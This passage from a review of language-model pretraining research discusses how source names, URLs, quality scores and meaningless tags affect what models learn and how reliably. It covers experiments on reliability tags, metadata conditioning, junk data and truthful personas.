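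It is unclear how much chatbot text recent crawls contain. Li and colleagues' collection should contain very little of ChatGPT's output, because it stops before 2023 and OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of November 2022. Its unfiltered pages would therefore be a good place to start studying where instruction following comes from. Researchers could train one model on those pages unchanged and another on a version that moves each answer to a different document from its question, then apply Hewitt and colleagues' three rules to both models. If the second model responded to requests about as well as the first, headings and ordinary prose would probably be enough to teach a model the connection between a request and its response.

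## Source names and other signs of reliability

Readers use a web address, a byline or a journal's header to judge what kind of text follows and how far to trust it. These are metadata, meaning information about a document that is separate from its body text. Developers usually discard web addresses before pretraining, but phrases such as "according to Reuters" remain because they are part of the text.

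A model could use these marks to predict text. An encyclopedia and a conspiracy site describe the Moon landings differently, so a model that can identify the source will have a lower loss. CTRL's control codes worked this way. A model might also learn more from pages with certain marks, so that their claims appear in its answers to questions that mention no source. The mark would serve as a label of quality only in this second case, which is much harder to show.

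### Tags with no meaning of their own

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect using marks that initially meant nothing to the model. They fine-tuned Pythia, a 2.8-billion-parameter model pretrained on The Pile, in two stages on facts about 4,000 famous people. Most of these people appeared only under an alias, a random string such as "xyz".

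Some training items were definitions, made up of a tag, an alias and a real name. The tags and aliases were random strings, so a definition might read "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". Other items paired a question about an alias with its answer, such as "What did xyz do?" and "Queen". Because each definition and question was a separate item, no definition was in the model's context when it answered a question.

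The first stage used two tags, each on the definitions of about 1,000 people. Answers to questions about an alias were true of the person named in its definition if the definition had the reliable tag, and false if it had the unreliable tag. For example, a definition with the unreliable tag might equate "abc" with Socrates while the answers placed abc in the UK. The model could therefore answer better by using the definitions with the reliable tag and ignoring the others.

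The second stage had only definitions, with new aliases for new people. It did not reward the model for treating the two tags differently, and the model's loss on the two kinds of definition was nearly identical. The researchers then asked the model six questions about each new alias, counting an answer as correct if it was true of the person in the definition. The model did better on aliases that had come with the reliable tag. This held over 20 runs, each with new random strings and a new division of the people into groups.

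Krasheninnikov and colleagues plot the effect as curves and describe the differences as "small but significant". The differences were larger when they asked directly for the name behind an alias, although overall accuracy was lower.

In the first stage, compared with aliases that had no definition, the model answered questions better about aliases with true definitions and slightly worse about aliases with false ones. It got some questions right even about aliases it had never seen, because some questions, such as those about a person's gender, have few possible answers. The second stage added a third tag that the model had not seen before. When asked for names, the model did better on aliases with this new tag than on those with the reliable one. The researchers could not explain this, though the model did better with the reliable tag when they merged the two stages into one. For questions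 about names, the two-stage experiment is therefore better evidence that the model learned to discount the unreliable tag than that it learned to favour the reliable one.

The researchers also varied how often the reliable tag marked true definitions and the unreliable tag marked false ones. When the reliable tag came with true definitions only half the time, the model treated the two tags alike, and the difference in treatment grew as the tags became more informative. At 95 per cent, the model absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true ones with the unreliable tag, even though the training questions contradicted the false ones.

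The effect first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and was stronger in larger models. The team also found it in Llama 2, in an image classifier, and, weakly, in a tiny model trained from scratch on number puzzles. The effect therefore does not seem specific to Pythia or to language.

### What the first stage might have changed

Krasheninnikov and colleagues' main hypothesis concerns gradients, the directions in which training items push a model's weights. Training on "qwerty xyz Cleopatra" helps the model to answer questions about xyz only if the definition and the questions push the weights in similar directions. With $g_D$ for the gradient of a definition and $g_Q$ for that of a question with its answer, the researchers measured their similarity by

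$$\cos(g_D, g_Q) = \frac{g_D \cdot g_Q}{\lVert g_D\rVert\,\lVert g_Q\rVert}$$

They computed this similarity for the second-stage definitions before the model had trained on any of them. It was higher for definitions with the reliable tag, so the first stage had already prepared the model to learn more from them.

This explains how the effect works but not why the first stage produces it. The researchers suggest that ordinary training favours weights for which different batches of data produce updates in similar directions. That tendency is stronger with small batches, and the effect did weaken as batches grew, nearly disappearing when the model processed all the data at once. But accuracy fell on everything in those runs, so the evidence is inconclusive.

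Another possibility is that the model stores the two kinds of definition differently and learns to retrieve only one kind. If it checked the tag while answering, a probe should be able to find the tag in its activations. Probes failed when definitions had their usual order of tag, alias and name, but succeeded when the alias came before the tag. The researchers conclude that the model probably doesn't work out an alias's tag while answering. They still consider it plausible that the model retrieves only from where it stored definitions with the reliable tag, and gets noise for other aliases.

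A simpler reading is that the unreliable tag came to mean "is not". A model that reads "qwe is not Curie" needs only to understand the sentence, not judge its source, to avoid concluding that qwe is Curie. The researchers tested this by using "is" and "is not" as tags, without the first stage. The model absorbed the "is" definitions better when asked for names, but not when asked for facts such as the country where someone lived. Random tags affected answers to both kinds of question, so negation doesn't seem to explain everything. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) favors the view that the model infers the source's reliability as an explanation of its training data.

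In the main experiment, every statement with the unreliable tag was false, whereas no real website is always wrong. The runs with imperfect tags are closer to the web, where even a gossip site usually gets people's names right.

### Useful facts among junk

A source can also be worth marking because its facts recur, even if it is no more truthful than others. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied this with invented biographies that gave details such as each person's birth date, university and employer. They measured how many bits of this information a model stored, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Without junk data in training, models stored about 2 bits per parameter if each fact appeared 1,000 times, and about 1 bit if it appeared 100 times.

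They then made seven-eighths of the training text junk. It consisted of biographies of 100 million other invented people, each of whom appeared so rarely that the model could learn almost nothing about them. Training lasted eight times longer, so the useful facts still appeared 100 times. The table shows how much of the useful information the models stored, relative to a model that saw each fact 100 times without junk:

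| Training text | Appearances of each useful fact | Relative amount stored |
|---|---|---|
| No junk | 100 | 1 |
| Seven-eighths junk | 100 | as little as 1/20 |
| Seven-eighths junk | 300 | 1/3 |
| Seven-eighths junk | 600 | 2/3 |
| Seven-eighths junk | 1,000 | about 3/4 |
| Seven-eighths junk, useful documents marked | 100 | 1/2 |
| Seven-eighths junk, useful documents marked | 300 | 1 |
| Seven-eighths repetitive text about 1,000 people | 100 | 1 |

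Putting one special token at the start of every useful document raised the amount stored about tenfold, from a twentieth to a half, without any explanation of what the token meant. The last row shows that repetitive text did no harm, so the damage came from a constant supply of new facts that never became useful.

Allen-Zhu and Li compare the token to writing "wikipedia.org" before every Wikipedia paragraph, and they state in their abstract that domain names significantly increase a model's knowledge capacity. Their experiment, however, used one artificial token and two artificial sources. The token was also unusually helpful, because the useful and junk biographies were written in the same way and only the token distinguished them. On the web, a product listing and an encyclopedia article look different from the first line, so a model may need much less help telling them apart.

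The junk facts were as accurate as the others, but the model saw them too rarely. The experiment shows that a mark can help a model spend its capacity on facts that recur, while Krasheninnikov and colleagues' tags signalled whether a statement agreed with other text. A real source name could do both, since facts in an encyclopedia tend to be correct and to appear elsewhere.

### Web addresses at the top of each page

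Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, trained models on real web text labelled with its real addresses. In their method, MeCo, a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org" precedes each document for the first 90 per cent of training. The line is part of the model's input, but the loss covers only the document. The last 10 per cent of training uses plain documents so that the model also works without addresses. A model trained with addresses throughout averaged only 50.3 per cent on ordinary tests without them.

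They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens that had already passed Li and colleagues' quality filter. With MeCo, the model averaged 56.7 per cent on ten tests of knowledge and common sense, compared with 55.7 for standard training. A standard model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7, so MeCo used a third less data for the same score. They also found gains on two less heavily filtered corpora and at model sizes from 600 million to 8 billion parameters.

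Two of the ten tests, on elementary science and common misconceptions, account for 85 per cent of the average improvement; their scores rose by 5.2 and 3.3 points. The extra 80 billion tokens also helped these two tests most. MeCo lowered scores on three other tests and did not make the model better at predicting ordinary text. Gao and colleagues trained each model only once, though they report that variation between runs should be low.

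### Replacing the addresses with codes

To find out what the addresses contributed, Gao and colleagues trained more models with other information in their place:

| Information before each document | Example | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 55.7 |
| Site name (MeCo) | en.wikipedia.org | 56.7 |
| Full address | en.wikipedia.org/wiki/Bill_Gates | 56.8 |
| Ending of the site name | org | 56.2 |
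| Random code for each site | 7dsjuj3a-olp0 | 56.7 |
| Topic chosen by another model | Technology leader biography | 56.6 |

The codes are the most informative control. Every page from a site had the same code, so the codes still identified which pages belonged together. But a code doesn't contain words such as "news" or "university", and it doesn't appear on other websites. The codes worked as well as the real names, so the benefit in training came from grouping the documents, not from what the names meant.

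Reliability may still have played a part. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' tags were also meaningless strings, and their model still learned which one to discount. A model trained with codes could likewise learn that pages marked "7dsjuj3a-olp0" tend to agree with the rest of the corpus. Gao and colleagues leave this open, suggesting that the model may learn to prioritise useful sources, or may simply organise its knowledge better without learning which groups are good.

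The topic labels somewhat favour the simpler explanation, since "technology leader biography" gives little information about whether a page is accurate, yet it helped nearly as much as an address. A sharper test would train one model on pages grouped by site and another on pages grouped only by reliability, with a single code for all the sites that fact-checkers rate highly.

The meaning of a name does seem to matter after training. Gao and colleagues put different web addresses before test questions, without example answers. On a test of common sense, their model scored 54.7 per cent with no address, 60.9 with the trivia site factmonster.com and 53.6 with 4chan.org, an image board known for offensive content. Choosing an address to suit each test raised the average over the ten tests from 56.7 to 57.2 per cent. Some of these addresses were invented, such as factquizmaster.com. The model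 could only have used an invented address by recognising its parts, which it could not do with a random code.

The trivia site's address may have raised scores by signalling that a short factual question and its answer would follow, much as "TL;DR:" signals a summary, rather than because the model treated the site as reliable. On four tests, the 4chan address lowered scores by only 0.6 to 2.9 points, less than one might expect if the model treated the site as a source of falsehoods.

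### When metadata gets in the way

A model that is always given the source of a text gets less practice at inferring it. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) showed in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* that this can do harm. They generated strings of symbols from 32 artificial grammars, each using one of two possible rule sets at each of five levels. The metadata identified the rule set used at none, one, three or all five levels. Half of the training strings came with metadata.

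For the test, the researchers gave the model the beginning of a string, with no metadata, and checked whether its continuation was grammatical. The table shows the share of correct strings by the length of the beginning:

| Levels revealed in training | 5 symbols | 10 symbols | 25 symbols | 50 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| One | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
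| Three | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| All five | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

Given only five symbols, the models that had received the most metadata failed almost completely. Probes showed that they failed because their activations at that point held almost no information about which rules were in use, unlike those of the model trained without metadata. Longer beginnings closed the gap, and moderate amounts of metadata then gave a small advantage. Revealing all five levels never clearly helped. On average, the models predicted the next symbol equally well when they had no metadata, so the problem would not have appeared in the usual training curves.

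*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) reports a similar result on web text, though without the harm. The researchers trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages, putting the full URL before 90 per cent of the documents. When prompts contained five worked examples, the model trained with URLs averaged 47.8 per cent on nine tests, compared with 46.7 for the standard model, and it needed only 60 billion tokens to match the standard model. Without examples, the scores were 46.9 and 46.7. A longer prompt presumably gives the model more evidence about what kind of document it is in.

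Fan and colleagues couldn't reproduce MeCo's gain. Their version, with the plain documents at the end, scored 46.7, the same as standard training. They say differences in data, models and evaluation software might explain this. Adding a quality score to the address made the results worse than using the address alone.

They also tested quality scores by themselves, which are the closest thing in these experiments to an explicit label of reliability. An automatic classifier had rated each page for educational value, and the scores made no difference. But the corpus had already lost all its low-rated pages, which left only three whole-number scores. In a follow-up, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, used finer scales. All prompts contained five examples:

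| Information before each document | Average (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7 |
| Full address | 47.7 |
| Quality score, three levels | 46.6 |
| Quality score, finer scale | 47.3 |
| Topic and format, from fixed lists | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, in free wording | 47.3 |
| Five new tokens with no content | 47.1 |

The follow-up concludes that metadata has to be fine-grained to help. The table fits this, but its last row is a reason not to read much into the differences. Five tokens that carried no information about the document gained 0.4 points, compared with 1.0 for the full address, and the finer quality score gained only 0.2 more than the blank tokens. Fan and colleagues suggest that the model learned by itself to use the blank tokens to represent quality. If so, a model can learn from the text alone much of what a quality label would supply.

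Combining the address with the finer quality score sped up learning at first but had no lasting benefit. The researchers also moved metadata to the end of each document, where the model had to predict it. A topic and format in free wording gave 47.3 per cent there, the same as when placed at the beginning of the document. A label at the end can't help the model to predict the document, so this gain must have come from learning to recognise what kind of text it had read.

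### Truthfulness without a mark

*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that models group authors into types, called personas. If authors who get their facts right also share features such as a formal style, a model can infer from a few words that it is reading one of them and continue truthfully, even without a web address or byline. The model would learn this pattern from the bottom up, with agreement between many authors taking the place of a label.

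Their evidence from an existing model comes from testing Alpaca, a model already tuned to follow instructions, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. A probe given only the model's activations for a question could predict whether the model would answer truthfully, with a score of about 65 out of 100, better than guessing. The researchers take this to mean that the model infers a type of author from the question. The probe may instead have detected which questions were hard, although it beat guessing within five of the six largest question categories.

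They then fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers to some of the questions and tested it on unrelated ones. The share of answers rated truthful rose from 39 to 74 per cent according to an automatic judge, and from 32 to 58 per cent according to human judges. Training on untruthful answers lowered the automatic judge's figure to 10 per cent. The same amount of training on ordinary quiz or search questions brought no improvement, so practice at answering questions doesn't explain the result.

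A model could do better on TruthfulQA simply by learning to reject a question's premise, without any idea of a truthful author. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that many of the questions contain a false assumption and that "no" is often the right answer. On a different set of misconceptions, truthful training raised the score only from 54 to 59 per cent, well within the margin of error, although untruthful training clearly lowered it to 31 per cent.

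To connect the behaviour to pretraining, the researchers trained small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic. Each operator had a true and a false meaning, such as addition for the true one and subtraction for the false one. In one version of the data, two authors nearly always used the true meanings and two nearly always used the false ones. In the other, each author was truthful about a different set of operators. In the first version, where the truthful authors formed a recognisable group, the researchers could use probes to predict much more easily whether the model was about to answer truthfully.

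However, each equation began with a token that identified its author. That token works like a byline, so the experiment shows that a model can group named authors by their record. It doesn't test whether a model could group unnamed authors by style alone. To test that, the researchers could have removed the author tokens and given the truthful authors a shared harmless habit, such as putting extra spaces around the equals sign.

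### Source names in ordinary corpora

Nobody seems to have shown that a model pretrained on an ordinary web crawl absorbs more from text with a reputable name on it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe their datasets as toys and leave real training data to future work. Gao and colleagues used real pages, but they measured test scores and didn't track which claims their models adopted. Natural bylines and journal names are also less regular than any of these marks. Their position varies from page to page, and they nearly always come with a matching style.

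Researchers could separate the effect of a source's name from that of its style by adding invented facts, for instance about a fictional river, to a model's later training. In one set of documents, the same sentences would appear sometimes under a medical journal's header and sometimes under a gossip site's. A second set would have no headers, but some documents would be written like a journal and others like a gossip column. The researchers would then ask the model about the river without naming a source. If only the headers affected its answers, the model would have learned to use names as labels. If only the prose style did, Joshi and colleagues' account would be closer to the truth.

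Text can agree with other training text and still be inaccurate. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that a common misunderstanding or conspiracy theory could make its sources look consistent. A model might then treat a large group of websites that repeat each other's claims the same way it treats an encyclopedia.

Developers have begun to add source labels at scale. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports training a model with 11 billion active parameters on documents that each began with a readable line giving the content type, language, domain and source. The model first learned to predict both this line and the text. Later, it still saw the line but learned to predict only the text. Such a model would suit the experiment with invented facts, although its labels are deliberate supervision.

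Recent models seem to handle sources in their prompts poorly. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark for media literacy, found that they did poorly on a fairly simple task, and suggested training with metadata as a possible remedy. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave versions of Gemma and Qwen a four-option question, a source's prediction and the source's stated accuracy. Both models moved substantially towards the predicted option even when the stated accuracy was 25 per cent, which is no better than guessing. They also did so at 0 per cent, which should have ruled the option out, and they moved more at 1 per cent than at 5 per cent. These tests measure how models use sources in their prompts, so they can't show how much the models absorbed from different sources during training.
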